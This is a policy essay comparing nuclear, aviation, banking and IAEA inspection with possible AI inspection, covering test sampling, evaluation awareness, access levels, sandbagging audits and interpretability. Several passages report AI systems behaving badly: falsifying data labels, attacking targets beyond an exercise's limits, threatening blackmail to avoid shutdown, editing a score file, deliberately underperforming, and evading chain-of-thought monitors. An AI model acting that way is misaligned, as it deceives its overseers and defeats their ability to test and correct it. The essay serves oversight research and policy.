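The NRC is now cutting back its inspections. In March 2026 the commissioners voted for measures that, together with other changes, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, though every plant keeps its two resident inspectors. They argue that they can tell from 25 years of results which inspections seldom find anything, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. By 2028, operators will lead the mock attacks that test their own security while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). GAO's *Nuclear Power* reported in September that the agency lost about 500 staff, net of new hires, in the two years to June 2026.

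Critics doubt that the plants will police themselves as well as inspectors do. "We have found stuff the plants did not find," an NRC employee says in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026). The agency's records can show where inspectors seldom find faults, but not how careful operators would be if inspectors came less often. An AI inspection agency would start without even those records, so it would have little basis for deciding which checks it could skip.

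### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Many of the FAA's standards are numerical. For instance, a wing must last three seconds without breaking under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. A failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

No manufacturer could prove that last figure through test flights, because being 95% confident would take about three billion hours of flying without a single failure. Engineers instead measure how often each part fails and combine the results. Suppose an accident requires two independent sensors to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance of both failing in any hour is then one in ten billion. The method depends on engineers knowing which parts matter and whether their failures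 are independent.

Most of the people who check aircraft for certification are employees of the manufacturer, according to AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*. The FAA authorizes the company to set up a unit that acts as the FAA's agent. The unit reviews the design and sends its findings to the FAA, which issues the certificate only if it agrees with them, according to Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*. The company must cooperate with FAA oversight, and officials can inspect its factories, technical data and products. The FAA calls delegation "a privilege, not a right" and can suspend it.

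Delegation saves the government from hiring thousands of engineers, and the company's staff usually know the design best. But it leaves few officials to check a lot of work. Around 2019, about 45 FAA employees oversaw some 1,500 people at Boeing doing delegated tasks. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process for Organization Designation Authorization* (2015) had already criticized how the agency staffed this oversight. In a 2017 document, later posted online as *Aircraft Certification "Transformation"* (2019), unions representing FAA staff objected to plans to take the agency's engineers out of the "critical path of certification".

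Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in steep turns at high speed, then changed it during development, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). The later version also acted at low speed, and with more force. But Boeing had not classed an MCAS malfunction as catastrophic, so its engineers did not think the system needed a second sensor.

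The department's inspector general found that both Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8*, concluded that FAA guidance did not adequately address new technology in an existing aircraft model. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The majority staff of the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions, its lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

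The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told airlines to instruct pilots how to respond to a malfunction, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when most other countries already had. Congress tightened the law on delegation in 2020. The following year, the inspector general was still unsure whether the FAA could spot the next serious problem at Boeing.

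### Banks

Several federal agencies examine banks. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, assign permanent teams to the largest ones. Examiners can see all of a bank's books and question its employees, and a large bank must have a full examination at least once a year. The OCC had about 3,500 employees in 2023, most of them examiners. Banks pay for the agency through fees. It hires many examiners early in their careers and trains them for several years.

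Examiners check whether banks meet certain numerical requirements. Large banks, for example, must fund at least 4.5% of their assets, weighted by risk, with a form of shareholders' money, so that the owners absorb losses before depositors do. Examiners also grade each bank from 1 to 5 on matters such as the quality of its management and its liquidity (whether it can pay depositors who want their money back). These grades depend partly on judgment. If examiners find a fault, they tell the bank to correct it. Their agency can then issue a legal order, impose a fine or remove an executive, and the authority that chartered the bank can close it.

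Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Most of the deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve (2023), Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, found that its own staff had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they did identify weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. When it collapsed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the review, wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve). Unlike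 the inspectors at Davis-Besse, who saw the deposits but did not understand them, the bank's supervisors often understood and recorded the faults, but the bank did not fix them promptly.

The bank also controlled some of the measurements. When its internal model showed that higher interest rates would put it over its own risk limit, managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. The measured risk then fell, although the bank still held the same bonds.

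Accounts differ on why supervisors were so hesitant. Barr blamed a 2018 law and the way the Federal Reserve carried it out, including a "less assertive supervisory approach", according to Baker City Herald's *Federal Reserve Takes the Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure* (2023). But he conceded in his review that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank, according to RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). A critic of the review, in American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley*, put more of the blame on inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate increases, though neither account excuses the supervisors.

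### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied these checks, known as safeguards, in 190 states and made more than 3,000 verification visits to over 1,300 sites.

Safeguards work much like bookkeeping. Each country declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors treat each plant, or part of a plant, as an account:

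unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a storage site starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. It should then hold 530 kg. If inspectors measure 527 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for, and they must decide whether someone took it or the measurements were slightly off. The IAEA's benchmark is 8 kg, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. The standard error of the whole calculation must be no more than about 2.4 kg for inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing that 8 kg is missing and only a 5% chance of a false alarm when none is missing.

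Inspectors can tell if 8 kg of plutonium, the benchmark amount, is missing from a small store, but not from a large plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. If such a plant handled 8,000 kg a year and the standard error was 1%, the error would be 80 kg, ten times the benchmark. So inspectors also use cameras, seal containers and check the accounts more often.

Iraq showed that a country could account for its declared nuclear material and still have a secret weapons programme. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and before 1991 inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where the declared material was in order. But in practice, routine inspections covered only agreed points at declared facilities, and Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium elsewhere, partly in other buildings at the same centre. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the United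 Nations gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large programme that had used several enrichment methods.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to close this gap. A country that accepts it must declare far more of its nuclear work and give inspectors access to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium, which are hard to clean up completely. But acceptance is voluntary. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol in force. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material.

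The agency also can't make a country comply. It has concluded that Iran ran an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s (IAEA). According to the IAEA (2025), Iran stopped sending accounting reports after military attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, and by early September it had let inspectors into only the Bushehr power plant. The agency can report a country to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

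### Testing the comparison with AI

| | What inspectors check | Standard | Right of entry | Staff | Power to stop operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants (NRC) | Equipment and how staff run it | Licence limits and federal rules | Immediate, as for employees | At least two residents per plant; about 150 in 2022 | Can order a shutdown |
| Aircraft (FAA) | Design and production | Strength and reliability rules | Factories, data and tests | About 45 overseeing some 1,500 Boeing delegates around 2019 | Can refuse a certificate or ground a model |
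| Large banks (Federal Reserve, OCC) | Capital, liquidity, assets and management | Numerical minimums and examiners' grades | All books and records | About 3,500 at the OCC in 2023 | Can restrict a bank; its chartering authority can close it |
| Nuclear material (IAEA) | Amounts of uranium and plutonium | The country's own declarations | Declared sites; more under the Additional Protocol | A few hundred inspectors | None |

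Leading AI developers have proposed similar inspections. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". For projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, they wanted an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards.

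Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a premise of such proposals in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that a model's safety depends largely on who uses it and for what. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, so they would put most defences elsewhere, such as in email filters. This is a good argument against certifying a model in isolation, the way the FAA certifies an aircraft. It is weaker for agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, since no malicious user had to ask them to. It also isn't an argument against inspecting how a developer monitors its agents.

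#### A measurable safe state

Inspectors can check a reactor's coolant leak against its licensed limit, but AI has no agreed measurement of this kind. Developers also can't calculate a model's failure rate as aircraft engineers do, because they can't divide the model into parts whose failure rates they know. Adding a second copy of the model as a check would not help as a second sensor does. Both copies have the same weights, so an input that makes one fail will probably make the other fail too. A different model might catch more mistakes, but only if it fails on different inputs.

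Banking shows that a country can run an inspection system on incomplete measurements and trained judgment. The risk is that examiners who rely on judgment can find it hard to justify drastic action against a profitable company before anything has gone wrong. AI examiners would face the same problem, and they would have no equivalent of the capital ratio to start from.

#### Something to count

The closest AI equivalent to nuclear material is computing power, since chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide. Model weights are very different from nuclear material because they can be copied. The theft of 8 kg of plutonium leaves a shortage that inspectors can look for, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft.

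Iraq's secret programme is a closer parallel, since developers also use models they have not released. An inspector who could test only the models the company submitted would miss the others, just as the inspectors at Tuwaitha had accurate information about the buildings they inspected but not about the ones that housed the secret programme. The law would therefore have to let inspectors look for models that the developer had not declared.

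#### A stable object

A nuclear plant can run for 40 years or more without its basic design changing. After an inspector tests an AI model, its developer can fine-tune it, connect it to new tools or give it more time to work on each problem, and any of these might change what it can do. The 737 MAX shows why such changes matter. Boeing changed the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, while the FAA was still certifying the aircraft, and the officials responsible did not fully understand the result.

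AI is easier to inspect in one way. A model's weights are a file, and a computer can reduce any file to a short code, called a hash, that would almost certainly differ if even one weight changed. An inspector could therefore confirm that a company was running the exact version officials had tested, which nobody can do with a steel lid that is slowly corroding. The hash would not reveal changes to the software around the model, so inspectors would need to record that software separately.

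#### A fixed site

Resident inspectors work at a fixed site. Training a frontier model also takes large, identifiable data centres, but the finished model can be moved almost anywhere. At two bytes per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes up one terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. If the developer has published the weights, inspectors no longer have a fixed site to inspect.

This is less of an obstacle than it seems for models that stay inside the company. Bank examiners read accounts, interview managers and check their answers against the records, wherever the bank keeps its money. Inspectors could do the same at an AI company, which also has staff, records and a chain of command.

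#### Inspectors trained elsewhere

The NRC could recruit from the Navy, which had trained reactor operators for decades. AI has no similar public institution, and most people who have trained a frontier model did so at a handful of companies. The OCC's practice of hiring beginners and training them itself is probably a better precedent, though much of what a recruit learned over several years of training would be out of date by the end. Money could reduce this difference more than the other four.

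### What the working regimes share

All of the American regimes give inspectors a right to enter even if the company doesn't want them there that day. The IAEA has legal rights too, but in practice its inspectors need the country to let them in, as Iran has shown.

These inspection regimes also have a standard in place before the inspector arrives. The standard doesn't have to be complete. A bank's capital ratio leaves out a great deal, but an examiner who finds the ratio too low doesn't have to persuade the bank that capital matters.

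Inspectors in all four systems depend heavily on information from the organization they inspect, so they need a way to check it themselves. Resident inspectors can go and look at a pump, and IAEA inspectors weigh the material. The FAA's checking was weakest when it relied on Boeing's assessments of MCAS. An AI inspector would need to be able to repeat some of the developer's tests and choose new ones, not just read the results.

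A legal power to stop operations matters less if officials are reluctant to use it. The NRC drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor and then compromised, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, and supervisors let findings accumulate at Silicon Valley Bank. In each case the company was operating normally, a stoppage would have been expensive, and the harm was still uncertain. Officials overseeing a frontier AI developer with a billion users would be in much the same position.

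Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires regulators to impose restrictions on a bank when its capital falls below set levels, so they can't simply wait. The rule did not help at Silicon Valley Bank because the bank's official capital ratio left out most of the losses on its bonds and looked healthy almost until the end. An AI law could attach automatic consequences to events that are easier to establish than a model's overall risk, such as a developer refusing inspectors access or missing a deadline to fix a known fault.

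The American regimes also require companies to hold an official approval, which they risk losing if they obstruct inspectors. A reactor operator needs a licence, an aircraft maker needs a certificate and a bank needs a charter. A frontier AI developer has no licence for officials to suspend, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would not create one. Congress could create one by statute, but a statute can't create the measuring instruments that AI inspectors lack.

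## Can inspectors judge a model whose workings nobody fully understands?

A common objection to AI inspection is that officials cannot inspect something nobody can explain. An engineer who certifies a wing can predict how it will behave under untested loads because he has a theory of why it holds. An inspector who watched a frontier model pass a thousand tests would have no such theory for predicting the next result.

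Drug regulators face a similar problem, and they approve some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. A company doesn't have to know how its drug works to get FDA approval, as long as the drug proves safe and has some benefit, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*. Metformin, a diabetes treatment, entered clinical trials in the 1980s, and researchers still can't fully explain its effect. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* lists the mechanism as unclear for 49 of 583 FDA approvals from 2013 to 2023, about one in twelve.

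Regulators can accept good evidence of what a product does instead of an explanation of how it works. Whether this would work for AI depends on whether inspectors can learn as much from testing a model as the FDA learns from drug trials.

### What drug trials have that model tests lack

A trial tests a drug for a defined use, such as one dose of a pill for adults with type 2 diabetes, and approval then covers that dose and those patients. A frontier model has many uses. The same model writes software, answers medical questions and works alone on a computer for hours, and good behaviour at one of these is weak evidence about the others. Drugs can raise a similar problem, since doctors may prescribe them for unapproved uses, where the evidence is also weak. A developer could make a model more like a drug by selling it for a single purpose, such as sorting insurance claims, but customers mostly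 want a frontier model because it can do many things.

A drug also stays the same after its trial, but a developer can change a model a week after an inspection. An inspector can manage this fairly easily by limiting the verdict to the exact version tested, identified by its hash and a record of the software around it.

A drug trial's sample is much harder to reproduce in AI testing. Researchers recruit patients who resemble the people who will take the drug, then assign them at random to the drug or to a dummy pill, so that any difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. The people who write tests for AI models usually choose questions because they are difficult, worrying or easy to grade, and nobody draws them at random from future use. Few patients try to make a medicine harm them, but some of a model's future users will spend weeks looking for a request that gets past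 its safeguards.

OpenAI came closer to a real sample before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, left each conversation unchanged up to the last step, and had Astra redo that step while software simulated the results of its commands. An automated monitor then checked for serious misbehaviour, such as using a secret login key without permission. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's tasks, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

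Allowing for chance, Astra's true flag rate on such tasks was probably between 0.04% and 0.09%. This measurement is useful and gives much of what a drug trial would provide. But OpenAI's staff are not typical users, the test covered only one step of each task, and the monitor may have missed some misbehaviour.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose an inspector runs a model 1,000 times and sees no harmful act. If the true rate of harmful acts is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is

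(1 − p)^1000.

If a model failed in 0.3% of runs, the chance of seeing 1,000 clean runs in a row would be about 5%. An inspector who sees 1,000 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. After n clean runs, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

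A rate just under 0.3% would still mean almost 3,000 harmful acts in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the inspector would need three million clean runs. That is possible for short exchanges, and in this respect AI is easier to test than a drug, since no company could recruit three million patients. It is much less practical for tasks that take an agent hours. Even one in a million may be too many if the harmful act is serious and the model has a billion users.

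The calculation also assumes that the inspector notices every harmful act. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns medical reviewers that they can't infer from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless, and tells them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the software grading an AI test catches only half of the harmful acts, the limit after 1,000 clean runs doubles to 0.6%.

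The assumption that runs are independent is stronger than it appears. An inspector might reach 1,000 runs by repeating ten scenarios 100 times each. If the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, those runs amount to only about ten independent tests. Even if the ten scenarios were a random sample, the limit would then be about 26%.

Results from Astra suggest that the scenario does matter this much. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels, and it did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. An inspector who stopped after 1,000 runs would have had an 18% chance of seeing no false labels. Apollo then added an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate with that explanation is 0.015%. Each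 rate applies to only one version of one task, so an inspector who tried only the second version would have missed the falsification that occurred in the first.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw a similar effect in simulated hacking exercises. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

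### Models that recognize tests

All of these figures are a reliable guide to ordinary use only if a model behaves the same way in tests. Unlike a drug in a trial, a model can behave differently when its input contains signs of a test, such as a scenario that is too neat or a task that resembles a published exam. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness."

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model judged 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and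 Google) scored higher than that developer's older ones.

The real sessions came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. The study also measured what models can do when asked, which required assuming that they answer honestly. It doesn't show whether a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

When Apollo tested Astra at its highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 50.6% of samples. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because of this awareness and the short time available for testing.

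Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment on whether a model behaves differently when it recognises that a scenario is fake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model never threatened blackmail. The researchers then found patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to words such as "fake" and "fictional", switched them off and ran the scenario again. This time it threatened blackmail in some runs. Switching off the patterns might have disturbed the model in other ways, so the experiment can't establish what it would do to a real executive. It is still a good reason not to rely on the original result as evidence of how the model would behave.

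Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, if it treats the scenario as a game in which nobody gets hurt. During the UK institute's hacking exercises, Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced the attacks. Inspectors should still take such attacks seriously, because in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then went beyond what they were allowed to do.

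Running more tests is a poor remedy if the model can recognize when it is being tested. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 1% of real uses but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of tests. It would then act harmfully in only 0.1% of test runs, and an inspector who did 1,000 runs would have a 37% chance of seeing no harmful behavior. If the model recognized every test, no number of runs would reveal the problem.

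Making tests resemble real use helps more, and that was one purpose of OpenAI's exercise with its own past tasks. The company asked another AI model to pick the real session from a pair, and the model wrongly picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which several models had produced.

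### What more access to the model adds

How much an inspector can learn depends partly on how much of the model the developer lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels of access that people in the field now commonly use.

| Level | What an inspector can do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | Send inputs and read outputs | Direct evidence of behaviour |
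| Grey box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | A more efficient search for inputs that cause failures |
| White box | Examine all the weights and internal activity, and fine-tune the model | The strongest search for failures, study of mechanisms, and tests for abilities that training has suppressed |

An inspector who can only query a system often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from separate filters that block dangerous requests. The difference hardly matters to an ordinary user, but it would matter a great deal if someone stole the weights, because the thief would get the model without the filters.

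The right to fine-tune also matters because training a model to decline harmful requests often leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and further training can make it accessible again. An inspector who can fine-tune the model can measure what it can do without that restraint. This is arguably the most important test for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, since anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it too.

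Casper and colleagues also argue that nobody can guarantee anything about a system from a finite number of queries without further assumptions about how it works. Knowledge of the mechanism could supply those assumptions, as an engineer's theory of wings does. But they concede that researchers can't yet analyse a large model that thoroughly, so white-box access makes stronger evidence possible without guaranteeing it.

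*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing. It argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, because queries show how the actual system behaves, whatever its internal design, and carry less risk of a leak than deeper access does. The two papers are compatible, since an audit that only queried the model would be as incomplete as one that only studied its weights.

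*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators usually get limited access, limited technical information and little time, and argues that deeper access would make them less likely to miss a dangerous capability. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could see the model's reasoning for only two of them. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, so it had to compare Astra's evaluation awareness with that of an older model.

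Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access, because an inspector with a copy of the weights could leak or lose them. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would let the Energy Department demand the weights anyway. Casper and colleagues suggest two safer arrangements. Inspectors could run their analyses on the developer's servers, through an interface that returns the results but not the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. The first is cheaper, but nobody has yet designed an interface that is fully secure and flexible enough for a thorough inspection.

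Outside assessments also have no agreed protocol. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on what they should cover or how companies should act on the results, and calls depth of access a central difficulty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels". A scale like this would let Congress specify in a statute how thorough an inspection must be. At present, two auditors could both report finding no problems even if one had queried the model for a weekend and the other had fine-tuned it for a month.

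### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can measure how good auditors are by planting a fault in a model and having a separate team look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), teams with different levels of access searched for a planted objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) follows that approach to study sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance that could make a dangerous model look harmless in a capability test.

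Taylor and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had a "red team" of three or four people prepare five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a password, and the researchers used the password to confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three models were sound, but the red team had given them odd habits that might look suspicious. Marks and colleagues' game had no such decoys. Without decoys, an auditor could do well by accusing every model.

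A "blue team" of similar size had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts, and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three sound models. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it judged two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

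The deliberately underperforming models showed their full ability after the blue team trained them on a single correct answer to a test question. The same training also raised the scores of some models that hadn't been underperforming on purpose, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. That may not matter for many inspections. If training lifts a model's score on a hacking test from 40% to 80%, 80% is the better estimate of what it can do, whatever the reason for the first score. Inspectors can use this method only if they have the right to fine-tune the model.

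The experiment has several limits. The red team trained the faults in deliberately, as a dishonest developer might, and accidental faults could be easier or harder to find. All the tests had clear right answers, which many dangerous tasks lack. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often auditors would fail in general, because they had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round.

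*AuditBench* (2026) used more models and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to a country. The agent could use tools to question the models or examine their internal activity. It succeeded most often with tools that had a second AI model write many varied prompts, and these tools need only black-box access.

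This seems to contradict Casper and colleagues, but it may only mean that the present tools for examining a model's internals are immature, or that the agent used them badly. Still, if Congress gave inspectors all of a model's weights, they might learn more about some faults by asking the model a wide range of questions.

False accusations would be a bigger problem in real inspections than in these games, because serious faults are presumably less common. As a made-up example, suppose that one model in 20 has a hidden fault, and that a method flags 80% of the faulty models but also 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Such a flag could justify further investigation, but it would be a weak basis for keeping a model off the market.

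### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability could give inspectors evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in a test. The method behind Anthropic's blackmail experiment is one of the most promising recent examples. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. As a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers at each stage, which the next stage then updates. The lens turns the list at one stage into a score for every word the model knows:

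word scores ≈ U × J × h

Here h is the list of numbers. J describes how a small change in h would, on average, change the list at the final stage, now or later in the text. The researchers calculate J from 1,000 varied passages. U is the part of the model that turns the final list into word scores. The highest-scoring words are those the current activity tends to make the model use at some point, even if it never uses them in this text.

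The researchers then tested whether these patterns affect the model's answers or merely accompany them. They gave a Claude model a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through processing, although the word was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

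Anthropic used the lens on a real product when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file of scores instead. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as the model typed the false values. Anthropic also applied the lens to a model that researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. The patterns for "fraud" and "secretly" appeared even on ordinary requests where the model's output looked unremarkable, but no such patterns appeared in an unmodified model.

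An inspector could use readings like these to decide where to look, but they would be weaker as proof. The pattern for "manipulation" might appear because a model is manipulating something or because it has noticed manipulation by someone else. A reading without worrying words would be even weaker evidence. Unless researchers extend the lens, it finds only concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Its readings are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's stages. Anthropic, which calls the lens an imperfect tool, estimates that the patterns the lens detects account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

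### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, can be read without special tools, and it helped the UK institute interpret Astra's attacks in the hacking exercises. In a set of runs chosen because they were likely to tempt the model, Astra always considered the limits of the exercise in its reasoning, yet often went on to break them. Someone who saw only the attacks might have assumed that the model had overlooked the limits. Ambiguous instructions were probably still part of the cause, since clearer ones stopped most of the attacks.

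But a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it in the chain of thought, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their real reasoning. Inspectors therefore have better evidence when a chain of thought contains an incriminating passage than when it looks innocent.

OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The reasoning is often shorter and less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. Monitors that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning were much better at detecting sabotage. Actions alone reveal less about sandbagging, because a deliberate failure can look just like an unintended one.

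OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that the evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. It also concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. The system card adds that similar declines in future models would soon leave the company much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Inspectors should have access to the chain of thought while it is informative, but a law that made reading it the main check could be outdated within a few model generations.

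### Verdicts an inspector could defend

An inspector can already defend a finding that a model has a dangerous capability. If the model breaks into a realistic practice network and a second examiner can repeat the result, nobody has to explain how the model did it. Evaluation awareness, which can lead a model to hide its abilities, is less of a problem here because a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks. The inspector would still have to rule out cheating, which could happen if the answers were in the model's training data.

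Inspectors can also defend measured rates if they state the conditions. They could report that Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs of a particular exercise, and in 0.4% when the instructions were stricter. They could compare two versions of a model on the same exercise and say which did better. A developer could dispute the exercise's relevance, but it could also check the numbers by rerunning the exercise.

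Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one. If inspectors fine-tune a model on good examples and give it suitable tools and enough time, and it still fails, they can say that it probably lacks the ability. Taylor and colleagues' results support this inference only for tasks with clear right answers. The verdict should lapse when the developer changes the model or someone finds a better way to use it.

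An inspector could not defend a claim that a frontier model is safe, or that it has no hidden objective. Either claim would have to cover uses that nobody tested, users who are trying to make the model fail, and the model's behaviour when nothing in its input suggests a test. An inspector also could not defend a precise probability of catastrophe, although the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits with catastrophic risk seems to call for one.

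Congress could therefore get more reliable work from inspectors by tying legal duties to the capabilities a model demonstrates than by requiring them to certify that it is safe, as the 1838 steamboat act required for boilers. OpenAI's safety framework already works this way. Once the company judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, it had to apply stronger safeguards, even to internal use. A similar law would require only findings that inspectors can support, but it would miss any dangerous capability that nobody had thought to test for.

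## What could inspectors examine at the company, beyond the model itself?

Training a frontier model produces many ordinary records. Data centres log which chips worked on which job, engineers save test results, security software raises alerts, and managers write down why they decided to go ahead or discuss it in messages. An inspector can read all this without understanding the model's internals, much as a bank examiner reads loan files. If a test shows that a model can break into a practice network, the inspector can use these records to establish whether the company knew, when it found out and what it did next.

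### What the records can answer

| Record | Question it answers | How it could mislead | How to cross-check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and compute records | What did the company train, and with how many operations? | A run is missing or has a false label | Chip counts, electricity bills, cloud invoices |
| Data documentation | What did the model learn from, and what did training reward? | A summary of trillions of text fragments omits what matters | Search a random sample of the data |
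| Internal test results | What did the company know about the model's abilities? | Staff report the best runs, or tests of an older version | Read the original logs and rerun some tests |
| Logs of internal deployment | Who used the model, for what, and with what permissions? | Some tools keep no logs, or an agent has altered them | Compare them with separate network logs |
| Security records for the weights | Who could copy the model? | The written policy differs from practice | Check access lists and stage a mock theft |
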